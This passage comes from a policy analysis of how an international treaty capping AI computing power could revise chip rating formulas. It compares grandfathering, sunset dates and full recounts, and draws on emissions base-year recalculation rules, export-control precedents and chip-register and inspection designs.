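- The exporter may not send parts for the owner to keep as spares, except to top up a stock of spares that the government had already authorised.

The rules for replacing whole machines are stricter than those for parts. An exporter may replace defective equipment free of charge, but not equipment that has worn out from normal use. A circuit board with components on it counts as a part, so an accelerator module inside a server probably qualifies for the easier rule, while the server itself does not. A replacement part has to go into something that was lawfully exported, but to replace a whole machine, the original must have been exported under a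 licence or authorisation from BIS. Read literally, that could exclude a server full of H800s exported before it needed a licence.

BIS made a similar distinction for chip-making tools in its answers of December 2023. It said that fitting a part for repair does not count as "production" of the tool, but that upgrading an installed tool counts as "development" and requires a licence, though a temporary general licence may cover it. A compute treaty could likewise let a chip keep its old rating through any repair that restored its original performance, but not through any upgrade. The refusal to replace worn-out machines would also be worth copying, because the number of chips with old ratings would never fall if owners could keep replacing them.

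BIS has since come closer to an express legacy clause, though for the rules on who needs a licence rather than how to measure a chip. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in, say, Malaysia. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that this still applied, after confusion over a later rule that the government had stopped enforcing. It added that "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise follow the regulations need not stop the ongoing use, storage, disposal or servicing of their chips because of the guidance.

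This gives an owner little protection. It lasts "until further notice", and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* advises operators to keep checking their obligations when they add capacity or take on new clients. A treaty party with 1,600,000 chips at stake would want the treaty to specify the protected activities and the end date.

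### Two ratings for one chip

Suppose the parties attach old ratings to individual chips, and both A and B then buy up to their caps. A uses its 50,000 units of headroom to buy about 20,800 more Y chips, and B uses its 100,000 to buy 125,000 more Zs. The register lists both at 1,000,000 units. In the new units, which both parties have just adopted as the better measure, A has 982,000 and B has 1,260,000, or 28 per cent more computing power than A.

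The register would also contain Z chips with two different ratings. An inspector who counts 10,000 of them in a hall cannot tell whether they total 6,000 units or 8,000 without knowing when each one entered the stock. This gives B a motive to pass off new chips as old ones, which would lower its total by 0.2 units per chip, and gives A a reason to suspect it. The listed-model variant avoids this problem by letting the understatement grow with every purchase.

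The balance on revision day is arguably not a serious problem, because the old cap was a bargain about particular machines and both sides had accepted B's 1,600,000 chips as compatible with it. This argument is weaker as a defence of the balance ten years later, and grandfathering gives owners a reason to prolong that balance by keeping their old chips in use.

### Owners keep old equipment longer

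Economists have studied this effect in environmental law, where rules that are stricter for new equipment than for old are called vintage-differentiated regulation. In 1982, Howard Gruenspecht examined American emission standards for cars. The standards applied to new cars and made them more expensive, so some drivers kept their old ones longer. Because the old cars were much dirtier, tightening the standards could raise total emissions for several years before lowering them.

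Power stations gave similar results. The US Clean Air Act set strict limits for new plants but exempted old ones unless their owners modified them substantially. This gave owners a reason to keep old plants running and to avoid improvements that might bring them under the new limits. Robert Stavins, reviewing this kind of regulation in 2006, concluded that it slows the replacement of equipment, makes pollution control more expensive in the long run, and under some conditions leaves emissions higher than no regulation would. The evidence on that last point is mixed. In a 1993 study of electric utilities, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that the rules kept older plants in service but found no clear effect on emissions.

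A cap would give chip owners the same incentive in a slightly different way. A new car costs more because of the standard, whereas a new chip takes up more of the cap than an old one that does the same work. If B is at its limit and retires 1,000 old Zs, it frees 600 units, which it can fill with any new chip on the market. The Zs were doing 800 units' worth of work, so B loses a quarter of that capacity however good the replacement is. Under a full recount, retiring the Zs would free 800 units, and B would lose nothing by replacing them.

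The incentive to keep installed chips is strongest for those the old formula undercounted most. B loses a sixth of a W's capacity by retiring it and a quarter of a Z's, so B would keep its Zs longest. The Zs' old ratings were also the main reason for the revision.

Owners also have reasons to replace old chips. Old chips use more electricity for the same work and take up space in data centres that are often short of both, and they may be unable to run some models that newer chips can. An owner with room under its cap would probably replace its chips at the normal rate, whatever their ratings. The effect on turnover therefore depends on how tight the cap is, since owners at their cap have a strong reason to keep old chips running with repairs.

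### How long a legacy class would last

Companies' accounts give a rough idea of how long accelerators last. In 2025 Meta began writing off most of its servers over five and a half years, and Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. These periods are estimates of economic life, and chips can keep working for longer. Google said late that year that its seven- and eight-year-old Tensor Processing Units were still fully in use. All three companies were free to buy replacements, so owners at a cap may keep their chips longer than these figures suggest.

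How quickly the legacy class shrinks depends as much on the age of the chips on revision day as on their lifespan. Suppose every chip retires exactly five years after purchase. If a party has bought the same amount of computing power every year, it loses a fifth of its original legacy stock each year. If its purchases have tripled every year, nearly all of its computing power is in young chips, and the legacy class barely shrinks until the end of the five years.

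| Years after the revision | Legacy computing power left, steady purchases | Legacy computing power left, purchases tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 97% |
| 3 | 40% | 89% |
| 4 | 20% | 67% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

If B's Z and W chips had the same spread of ages, the 260,000 units missing from its register would fall to 104,000 after three years in the steady case, but only to 232,000 in the fast-growing case. A treaty adopted today would start much nearer the fast-growing case, because it would arrive during a building boom.

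Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, is a plausible first legacy class. CNAS, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million of these chips by the end of 2025, about two million of them H200s. Sales peaked around the end of 2024, then fell sharply as buyers moved to newer models. If the chips last five years, those sold at the peak would stay in service until the end of 2029, and judging by Google's experience, some could still be running in 2032.

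A sunset date ends the advantage of old ratings whatever the owners do. The treaty might have old ratings expire five years after the revision, at which point any surviving Z counts for 0.8. Owners can plan for the date, and they have less reason to keep old chips running as it approaches, because the advantage will last for less time. If the cap stayed the same, B would need to cut its stock from 1,160,000 new units to 1,000,000 by then, which means retiring the equivalent of 40,000 Zs a year for five years without replacing them. If B had meanwhile filled its headroom with 125,000 new Zs, it would have to retire 65,000 a year.

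The length of the sunset determines how large the jump is on the last day. With a five-year sunset and chips that last five years, there is no jump, because the legacy chips have all been retired. With a three-year sunset, B's total would rise overnight by 104,000 units in the steady case and by 232,000 in the fast-growing one, so a short sunset can bring back the shock that grandfathering was meant to prevent. The parties could soften the jump by giving each chip its own expiry date, say five years after installation, so that old ratings lapse in the order the chips were installed. They could also withdraw legacy status in annual steps, as bank regulators have done with old forms of capital.

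## Recounting installed chips and restating the cap

Under a retroactive recount, every chip takes its new rating on the same day, however old it is. Unlike grandfathering, this doesn't require inspectors to know when a chip arrived, and it leaves owners no old ratings to protect. The recount disadvantages the party whose chips the old formula undercounted. In the running example, A's total drops from 950,000 to 932,000 units and B's rises from 900,000 to 1,160,000.

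Those totals are in the new units, but the parties agreed on the cap of 1,000,000 in the old ones. Leaving the number alone is a little like switching a country's road signs from miles to kilometres and keeping the speed limit at 60. The alternative is to convert the cap along with the ratings. Emissions accountants have the most practice at this, because companies and governments compare their emissions with past levels while the methods for estimating emissions keep improving.

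### How a company recalculates its base year

Thousands of companies report their emissions under the Corporate Standard, a rulebook from the GHG Protocol, which is a partnership of businesses, campaign groups and governments. The current edition dates from 2004. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #5* (2026), a set of slides for the experts who are revising the rulebook, quotes its main requirements. A company has to choose a base year for which it has verifiable data, report its emissions for that year, and adopt a policy for recalculating them. Three kinds of event trigger a recalculation if they make a significant difference to the base-year figure:

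- a change in the company's structure, such as a merger, the sale of a division, or the outsourcing of a process that produces emissions;
- a change in the method of calculation, or more accurate data;
- the discovery of a significant error, or of several errors that are significant together.

Ordinary growth or decline does not trigger one.

Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2019, its base year, and promised to cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2030, to 70,000 tonnes. In 2026 it emits 80,000 tonnes, a cut of 20 per cent. Researchers then find that one of its processes releases more gas than anyone had assumed. The better estimate raises the 2026 figure to 88,000 tonnes, which makes the cut look like only 12 per cent. The company then applies the same estimate to its 2019 production records and gets 112,000 tonnes. The cut from 112,000 to 88,000 tonnes is 21 per cent, and the 2030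 target becomes 78,400 tonnes.

The company then buys a competitor that emitted 28,000 tonnes in 2019 and emits 20,000 today. Its present emissions rise to 108,000, but the competitor's 2019 emissions are added to the base year, raising it to 140,000, so the cut is 23 per cent. If the company had instead built a new factory that emits 20,000 tonnes, its present emissions would also be 108,000. The base year would stay at 112,000 because the factory's emissions are a real increase, and the cut would shrink to less than 4 per cent. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8* (2026), staff told the working group in August 2026 that the reason for restating the base year is that changes in reported emissions should reflect actual changes in emissions.

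Each event has a counterpart in a compute treaty. A new formula is a change of method, and by the company's logic the parties should restate the cap. A register that lists 20,000 chips twice contains an error, which affects the cap only if the parties calculated it from the faulty count. A merger resembles a country joining a bloc that shares one cap. Buying chips is growth, and the cap has to stay the same because it would not limit anything if it rose with every purchase.

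WBCSD, one of the two organisations that convene the GHG Protocol, published the white paper *Understanding when and how to rebaseline due to methodological changes* in October 2024. The paper divides the second kind of event further. It recommends automatic recalculation when a company changes its reporting rules, its calculation approach or its characterisation factors, which convert amounts of different gases into a common unit. Better data should lead to recalculation only if the effect reaches 5 per cent. Under the same rules, adding a memory term to a treaty's formula would lead to automatic recalculation, while a new speed test for one chip model would do so only if its effect reached 5 per cent.

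The Corporate Standard recommends, but does not require, that a company use the same global warming potentials for its base year and its current year. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #14* (2026) reports a poll of experts in which 56 per cent preferred to keep the recommendation and 44 per cent wanted a requirement. A leak of 1,000 tonnes of methane counts as 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent with the IPCC's 2007 figure and 28,000 with its 2013 figure, so a company that uses the first for its base year and the second for its current year can report a 12 per cent rise from an unchanged leak. A compute treaty that made consistency optional would similarly let each party choose the combination of old and new conversion figures that suited it.

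### How large a change has to be

The Corporate Standard does not define "significant", and a company has to state a threshold only if it uses one. Some programmes that build on the standard have set their own threshold. Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions* cites the California Climate Action Registry, where companies recalculated once the changes since the base year added up to 10 per cent of base-year emissions.

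The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) sets the criteria for validating companies' climate targets. Its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) requires a company to recalculate if changes together alter any one of three "scopes" by 5 per cent or more. The scopes are the company's own emissions, those from the energy it buys, and those of its suppliers and customers. The company checks for mergers and similar changes as they happen, but for new methods and errors only at the end of its target cycle, which normally lasts five years. If it recalculates, outside reviewers check whether its existing targets still meet the standard. Companies can have targets validated under this version only from February 2027, according to SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here*, so nobody has yet been through a full cycle.

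The experts revising the Corporate Standard have argued for more than a year about whether it too should set a numerical threshold for recalculation. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #7* (2025) records that in May that year, 11 of 13 members of the responsible subgroup wanted a compulsory threshold. Six of the 11 insisted on a number, while the other five would also have accepted a qualitative threshold, such as a rule to recalculate after any major acquisition. When asked what the number should be if there was one, nine of 11 members chose 5 per cent and the other two abstained.

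By January 2026, 43 of 47 members of the full group had backed a compulsory threshold, and 13 of 18 in the subgroup wanted it to be numerical. The latest draft provisions, in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #8* (2026), require companies to set a numerical threshold and recommend 5 per cent or less. In the August poll, 24 of 35 members supported 5 per cent as the recommended maximum, six opposed it and five abstained. The GHG Protocol expects to consult the public on a full draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final standard in late 2028, so the wording could still change.

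Several of the objections in the August discussion apply more strongly to chips than to companies. One member pointed out that an error below the threshold can still decide whether a company has met its target. A country 1 per cent below its cap has the same problem, because a revision that raises its total by 2 per cent puts it over the cap but is well below any 5 per cent threshold.

Another member disliked percentages because 5 per cent of one organisation's emissions can exceed another's whole inventory. The big five American cloud and internet companies hold roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. Five per cent of that is 700,000, about a third of China's estimated stock. Under a treaty with a 5 per cent threshold, a shift of that size would be too small to count.

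Members also asked about small changes that build up over several years, and the staff accepted that the draft might need to be clearer about them. If a treaty ignores any revision that changes a total by less than 5 per cent, and the parties adopt four revisions that each raise B's ratings by 3 per cent, B's total would go from 900,000 to about 1,013,000. That is over its cap, though no single revision would have reached the threshold. The Californian rule avoids this by measuring changes from the base year.

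WBCSD recommends adding up changes in opposite directions regardless of sign, so that an error of minus 7 per cent and a merger of plus 3 per cent make 10 per cent and trigger a recalculation. This is sensible for unrelated events, since a merger should not hide an error. It hardly matters within a single revision of chip ratings, because if half of a party's total rises by a tenth and the other half falls by a tenth, the total is unchanged, and so is a cap scaled to match it.

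A 5 per cent threshold would also treat the two parties in the example differently. A's total changes by 1.9 per cent and B's by 28.9 per cent, so B would get a restated cap and A would keep the old one. Companies accept thresholds mainly because recalculation is expensive; one member warned in August about the added cost of outside assurance. If a treaty already has a register of chips by model, recalculation only requires multiplying each entry by a new rating, so there is little reason to adopt a threshold.

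### Years measured both ways

National emission inventories generally go back to 1990, and a government that adopts a better method often lacks the data to apply it to the early years. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines for national inventories describe several ways to join an old series to a new one. The overlap method works if the government can estimate some years by both methods. It takes the average ratio between the two results in those years and applies it to the years that only the old method covers:

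y₀ = x₀ × [1 ÷ (n − m + 1)] × Σ (yᵢ ÷ xᵢ)

Here x₀ is the old estimate for an early year and y₀ is its restated value. The sum runs over the years of overlap, m to n, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the old and new estimates for year i. Dividing by the number of years, n − m + 1, gives an average. The IPCC prefers an overlap of several years because the ratio in a single year may be unusual, and it advises against the method if the two sets of estimates have no consistent relationship.

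A treaty could create an overlap on purpose by rating every chip both ways for a few years before the recount. The cap would then play the part of x₀, as the one number that exists only in old units. Suppose B owned all its Z chips throughout but was still buying W chips:

| Year | Z chips | W chips | Old units | New units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 980,000 | 1.307 |
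| 2 | 1,000,000 | 450,000 | 825,000 | 1,070,000 | 1.297 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 | 1,160,000 | 1.289 |

The average ratio is 1.2975, which would turn B's cap of 1,000,000 into 1,297,508. Using the third year alone gives 1,288,889. The ratio falls from year to year only because B's mixture of chips changes. Switching formulas always raises the count for a Z by a third and for a W by a fifth. Averaging would therefore give B about 8,600 extra units for a mixture it no longer owns.

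The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing the two formulas one chip model at a time. If ratings come from speed tests whose results vary slightly between runs, the parties can test each model several times under both formulas and average the ratios. They can then calculate the totals from the stock on revision day, as long as they know which chips it contains.

### Corrected limits in treaties and statutes

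Article 5(3) of the Kyoto Protocol froze the exchange rates between gases until the next period, but the parties agreed to correct forest baselines during a period. From 2013 to 2020, a country earned credit for managing its forests only if they absorbed more carbon than a reference level. For most countries this was a forecast based on existing policies. The parties listed each country's level in a decision at Durban in 2011. A country that later changed the methods or historical data behind its level had to make a "technical correction", equal to the recalculated level minus the listed one.

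Suppose a country's listed level is 20 million tonnes absorbed per year and it reports 23 million, which earns it credit for 3 million. A better way of estimating soil carbon then adds 4 million tonnes to both figures. If the listed level is corrected to 24 million, the country compares it with a reported 27 million and still earns credit for 3 million. If the listed level stayed at 20 million, the country would earn credit for 7 million, 4 million of it from the change in method.

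The listed level stayed in the Durban decision, and the country reported its correction separately, so nobody had to renegotiate the text. The IPCC's guidance also kept policy assumptions out of the correction, so a country could update its soil data but could not later raise the amount of logging it had assumed. A compute treaty could do the same. Its text would keep the figure of 1,000,000, and its secretariat would publish a correction in the new units, using a formula the parties had agreed in advance.

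New Zealand faces this problem in its domestic climate law. Under the Climate Change Response Act, the government sets an emissions budget for each period of four or five years. The first three budgets, announced in 2022, allow 290, 305 and 240 million tonnes. The Act lets the government revise a budget when methods of measuring emissions have improved. In December 2024 the Climate Change Commission, the government's independent adviser, recommended revising existing budgets to account for such changes.

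That left ministers with an awkward choice. If they keep the old budget after a change of method, it becomes easier or harder to meet even though nobody decided that it should. If they revise it, they change a number that voters and businesses had treated as fixed, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether they did so because measurement improved or because the budget was hard to meet. It helps that the recommendation came from a body that does not have to meet the budget. In a compute treaty, a technical secretariat would fill this role, since either party could be suspected of proposing the conversion that suited its own chips.

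In 2006, American officials replaced the metric for computers in the export rules. The old metric, Composite Theoretical Performance, measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and had become a poor guide to real performance. The new one, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts floating-point operations of 64 bits or more and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which handle long lists of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The licensing threshold went from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. The United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the new figure in December 2005.

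No single factor converts the old threshold into the new one. A computer with vector processors reaches the new threshold of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while one with ordinary processors reaches it at 2.5 trillion. The change of metric was partly meant to alter how the two types compared, so a factor that kept the limit steady for one would have shifted it for the other. The officials chose the new threshold as a matter of policy and raised it repeatedly in later years. Export regulators can do this because they do not count installed machines towards a limit and can change a threshold again if it works badly. Two rivals bound by a treaty would have to renegotiate the cap at every revision, and each would already know how its own total was about to change.

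### Three ways to set the new cap

The parties can avoid a full renegotiation by agreeing on a conversion rule before they need it. Write C for the old cap, T for a party's total under the old ratings and T′ for its total under the new ones. Three rules are then possible:

- **Unchanged cap:** C′ = C
- **Own ratio:** C′ = C × (T′ ÷ T), using each party's own totals
- **Common factor:** C′ = C × (ΣT′ ÷ ΣT), using the combined totals of all parties

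In the example, the own ratios are 0.981 for A and 1.289 for B, and the common factor is 2,092,000 ÷ 1,850,000 = 1.1308.

| Rule | A's cap | A's headroom | B's cap | B's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision (old units) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Unchanged cap | 1,000,000 | 68,000 | 1,000,000 | −160,000 |
| Own ratio | 981,053 | 49,053 | 1,288,889 | 128,889 |
| Common factor | 1,130,811 | 198,811 | 1,130,811 | −29,189 |

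Keeping the cap unchanged is the simplest rule but the hardest to defend, because its effect depends on which chip the treaty uses as its unit, as the earlier conversion to Z-equivalents showed. The other two rules have the same effect whichever chip is the unit. Under the common factor, for example, a treaty that counted in Z-equivalents would put B over the cap by 36,486 Z chips, which equals the 29,189 units in the table (36,486 × 0.8). The choice of unit cancels out because it multiplies the old totals and the old cap by the same number, and the parties divide one by the other.

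The own-ratio rule restates a party's cap the way a company restates its base year. B uses 90 per cent of its cap before and after the revision, and A stays at 95 per cent. The number of chips each party can add may still change a little. Before the revision, B had room for 166,667 more Zs or 200,000 more Ws. It now has room for 161,111 Zs or about 215,000 Ws. The number of Ws increases because the W's rating rose by less than B's total did.

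Grandfathering with a fixed legacy total in effect gives B a cap of 1,260,000 units, while the own-ratio rule gives it 1,288,889. The own-ratio cap is 28,889 units higher because that rule also converts B's unused 100,000 units at B's favourable rate. A recount with caps scaled party by party is therefore close to grandfathering in its effects, except that it removes the incentive to hold on to old chips.

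Applying the common factor to the caps keeps them equal and eliminates more than four fifths of B's excess. To meet the new limit, B would have to retire 36,487 Zs, about 2 per cent of its chips, compared with 200,000 under the unchanged cap. But this rule also raises A's headroom from 50,000 to 198,811 units, enough for almost 83,000 more Y chips. A neutral revision, raising both parties' totals by the common factor, would have given A 56,541 units of headroom and B 113,081. Compared with that, the rule leaves combined headroom unchanged but moves 142,270 units of it from B, whose chips lost value, to A, whose chips gained it.

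How well a party does under the common factor also depends on its share of the combined stock. B does fairly well in the example because it holds nearly half, but a much smaller party would get little relief. On the older estimate, the United States has 74.4 per cent of the world's computing power and China 14 per cent. If a treaty between them set each cap at its holder's current total, and a revision then raised the ratings of Chinese chips by 30 per cent but left American ones unchanged, the common factor would be only 1.048. China's total would rise by 30 per cent and its cap by 4.8 per cent, so it would be 24 per cent over, compared with 30 per cent if the caps were not converted at all.

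### Parity and headroom

Emissions accounting favours the own-ratio rule, but it is a weak precedent for a compute treaty with equal caps, because an emissions baseline compares a party with its own past. A company that restates its 2019 figure does not gain permission to emit more than a competitor, because the two never had the same limit. Forest reference levels and New Zealand's budgets work the same way. Each country's number was based on its own circumstances, so correcting it did not break a promise of equality with other countries.

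The experts revising the Corporate Standard have discussed how far companies' emissions figures can be compared with each other. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #6* (2025) sets out one side's argument that a company can make its own figures comparable over time by using consistent data and methods, but can't make them comparable with other companies' figures because that depends on factors outside its control. Seven of ten subgroup members still thought that companies could put comparability into practice, and the revision is moving towards more standardised methods. Better comparisons would help investors and regulators, but nobody proposes to give two companies the same allowance and enforce it.

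Rivals who agree to an equal cap care how much each may hold relative to the other. Under the own-ratio rule, B may hold 31 per cent more computing power than A, by a measure that both have just accepted as the better one. The 31 per cent is B's ratio divided by A's (1.289 ÷ 0.981), so the more the old formula understated B's chips relative to A's, the larger the advantage A would have to accept permanently. A's legislature would be very unlikely to ratify that.

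B can reply, as it could under grandfathering, that A accepted B's existing machines by signing the treaty. If A gets room for 83,000 more of its fastest chips because a committee changed a formula, the revision itself has changed the balance, which restating the cap should prevent. This argument weakens as B uses its headroom, because A never accepted the chips B adds on its way to the limit of 1,288,889.

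No rule satisfies both sides, because only a neutral revision lets the caps stay equal while each party uses the same percentage of its cap as before. The parties could keep the caps equal and avoid any loss to B by scaling both by B's ratio, to 1,288,889. That would give A nearly 357,000 units of headroom, seven times what it had, and allow the two countries together 14 per cent more computing power than the common factor does. A treaty meant to limit computing power should not achieve fairness by raising the total allowed.

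The choice between the own-ratio rule and the common factor barely affects the total. The two caps add up to 2,269,942 units under the first and 2,261,622 under the second, a difference of less than half a per cent. People who support a cap because they fear what anyone might do with enough chips, as Scher and colleagues do, have little reason to prefer either. The dispute is over how the parties divide the allowance, which matters most to people who see the treaty as a way to keep two military rivals level.

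Since the totals are so close, the parties can also split the difference. They can set each cap at a weighted average of the two results:

C′ = C × [w × (own ratio) + (1 − w) × (common factor)]

A weight w of zero gives equal caps, and a weight of one gives caps that leave every party's percentage unchanged. B comes into compliance once w reaches about 0.185. At that weight its cap is 1,160,000, exactly its recounted stock, so it does not have to retire any chips but cannot add any. A's cap is about 1,103,000, which makes B's cap 5 per cent higher than A's instead of 31 per cent. A has about 171,000 units of headroom, more than three times what it had before the revision.

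## The records a recount needs

A register that stores only ratings cannot be recounted under a new formula. Suppose party B's entry is 900,000 units. B has 1,000,000 Z chips and 600,000 Ws, which come to 1,160,000 units under the new formula. But the same entry would also fit 1,500,000 Zs, which would come to 1,200,000, or 1,800,000 Ws, which would come to 1,080,000. The highest and lowest of these totals differ by 120,000 units, more than B's entire headroom before the revision.

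A recount needs more than a stored rating for each chip. The H100 and the H200 would both be recorded as 1, but a formula that adds a memory term with a weight of one quarter raises the H200 to 1.19. A list of 100,000 chips rated 1 could then total from 100,000 to 119,000 units, depending on how many are H200s.

### What to store

The simplest design is two linked tables. One has a line for each chip, and the other has a line for each model, with every property that a later formula might use. Nvidia's H20 would look like this (the date is invented):

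| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip: exact model** | H20, 96 GB | Links the chip to its specifications |
| **Chip: serial number** | Unique to the chip | Lets inspectors identify it |
| **Chip: site** | Building and hall | Tells inspectors where to look |
| **Chip: installation date** | 15 March 2024 | Decides whether an old rating applies |
| **Model: speed at each precision** | 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 296 trillion at 8 bits | TPP, or a formula that favours low precision |
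| **Model: memory** | 96 GB | A memory term |
| **Model: memory bandwidth** | 4.0 TB/s | An inference term |
| **Model: interconnect speed** | 900 GB/s | A term for links between chips |

Say an owner registered 10,000 H20s while the treaty used TPP alone. At 0.15 of an H100 each, they count for about 1,500 units. The parties then adopt a formula that gives TPP a weight of one half and memory and memory bandwidth a quarter each, all relative to the H100. The H20 has 1.2 times the H100's memory and about 1.18 times its bandwidth, so its new rating is

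0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 1.18 = 0.67

The secretariat does this calculation once and multiplies every H20 entry by 0.67. The owner's 10,000 chips now count as 6,700 units, without a site visit.

The model field has to be exact. Under this formula, extra memory alone adds 4 per cent to the rating of the 94 GB H100, so an entry of "H100" is not enough.

It also makes sense to store properties that the current formula ignores. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for halting large training runs. Its trigger would depend on operations alone, because the paper treats memory speed and interconnect bandwidth as too complex and variable for a clear threshold. That is a fair reason to leave those properties out of a limit, but recording them takes almost no effort.

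### The registers in existing proposals

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most specific register. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party would list the location, type, quantity and interconnects of the chips in its large clusters, with serial numbers "where available". It would update the list at least every 90 days. The list does not include speed, memory or installation dates, though speed and memory can be looked up from the chip type. It also leaves out clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, and parties would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and stop small holdings from being combined. A national cap would require counting or estimating those holdings.

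Other proposals would track each chip throughout its life. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer from the factory to the chip's destruction. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a registry of production volumes, specifications and sales, and a separate database of serial numbers, past owners, declared uses and transfers. None of these proposals would record when a chip was installed, and the closest substitute they offer is a dated list of transfers.

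Ansari considers chip registries feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The small number of facilities helps with registering new chips, but much less with chips that left the factory before the registry opened.

Inspectors could start checking a register without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a sampling method in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random from a site's list and the operator has to produce those chips. A minimum holding period after delivery stops the operator from claiming that it has just shipped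 the requested chips.

A fairly small random sample is enough to check whether listed chips are missing. If a fraction f of them is missing, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 per cent missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including one, whether the site has 20,000 chips or 200,000. With 0.1 per cent missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The same visit can confirm that each sampled chip is the listed model, which matters more for a recount than whether a few chips are missing.

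Sampling from the list cannot find chips that are not on it. To find those, the 2023 paper suggests counting the chips in each server room, reading some of their serial numbers, and watching the exits so that nobody moves equipment during the inspection. Its review of nuclear inspections found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors learned of secret facilities mostly from intelligence agencies. If chips follow the same pattern, a recount of the declared stock would be fairly reliable, and most of the error would come from undeclared chips.

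Governments may object that a detailed register shows rivals which sites to spy on or attack. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union also exchanged lists of missile bases. The recount does not use sites or serial numbers, so the inspectorate could keep those confidential and publish only chip models and quantities.

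### Which rule needs which data

| Rule for installed chips | Data required |
|---|---|
| Old ratings for individual chips | Model, serial number and verified installation date of every chip |
| Old ratings for listed models | Models and numbers, plus production dates if there is a cut-off |
| Fixed legacy total | Models and numbers on revision day |
| Full recount, unchanged cap | Models and numbers today |
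| Full recount, restated cap | Models and numbers on revision day, rated under both formulas |

Installation dates are the hardest of these to verify. A manufacturer's records show when it made or shipped a chip, but the chip may then have spent a year in a warehouse. A treaty can avoid relying on installation dates by letting every chip whose serial number is registered on revision day keep its old rating, but only if the register is correct on that day.

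Updates every 90 days are not frequent enough to establish which chips were installed on revision day. At the threefold annual growth that CNAS estimates for the United States, a stock grows by 31 per cent in 90 days, so almost a quarter of the chips present on revision day could have arrived since the last update. Parties that want to keep old ratings for individual chips would need a special count that day, and would have to agree on it before knowing whose chips the new formula favoured.

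### Chips without records

Some chips will have no usable records. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten break these down into 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or to owners it cannot identify. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The facilities that Epoch has catalogued house only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

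Companies face a similar problem when they need to recalculate an old year's emissions but lack the data. The experts revising GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard discussed it in September 2025. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #9* (2025) lists three options: estimate the missing figures, disclose that there was no recalculation, or choose a later base year. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #9* (2025) records how many of the 12 members polled considered each estimation method suitable. The right-hand column shows how each method would apply to chips.

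| Method | Votes | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Activity data from the year in question | 10 | Invoices, customs forms and the manufacturer's sales records |
| Scaling by a proxy, such as revenue | 8 | Electricity use of the building |
| Industry averages | 7 | Typical computing power for a cloud company with the same sales |
| Overlap between old and new methods | 6 | The average change in rating for the party's documented chips |
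| Similar assets | 5 | The mix of models at a comparable site |
| Extrapolating a trend | 5 | Past stock inferred from later purchases |

Invoices are the best substitute for a register because they usually give the model and the quantity. If they survive, missing specifications hardly matter. One member of the working group suggested that a company with only this year's emission figures for a supplier could assume that they had not changed. That assumption is risky for a steelworks, but a similar one is safe for an H20 because the chip's memory is fixed.

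Electricity use is a rougher guide. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so an unregistered hall that draws 30 megawatts might hold 30,000. The estimate will be too high if the chips are older and less efficient. It also cannot be converted to a formula that includes memory, because a power meter does not show how much memory the chips have.

The overlap method works better for chips than for emissions when records include the old rating but not the model name. B's documented stock rose by a factor of 1.289, so the method converts an entry of 100,000 old units with no model name to 128,900 new units. The true figure is between 120,000, if the chips were all Ws, and 133,333, if they were all Zs. The estimate is therefore at most 7.4 per cent too high or 3.3 per cent too low.

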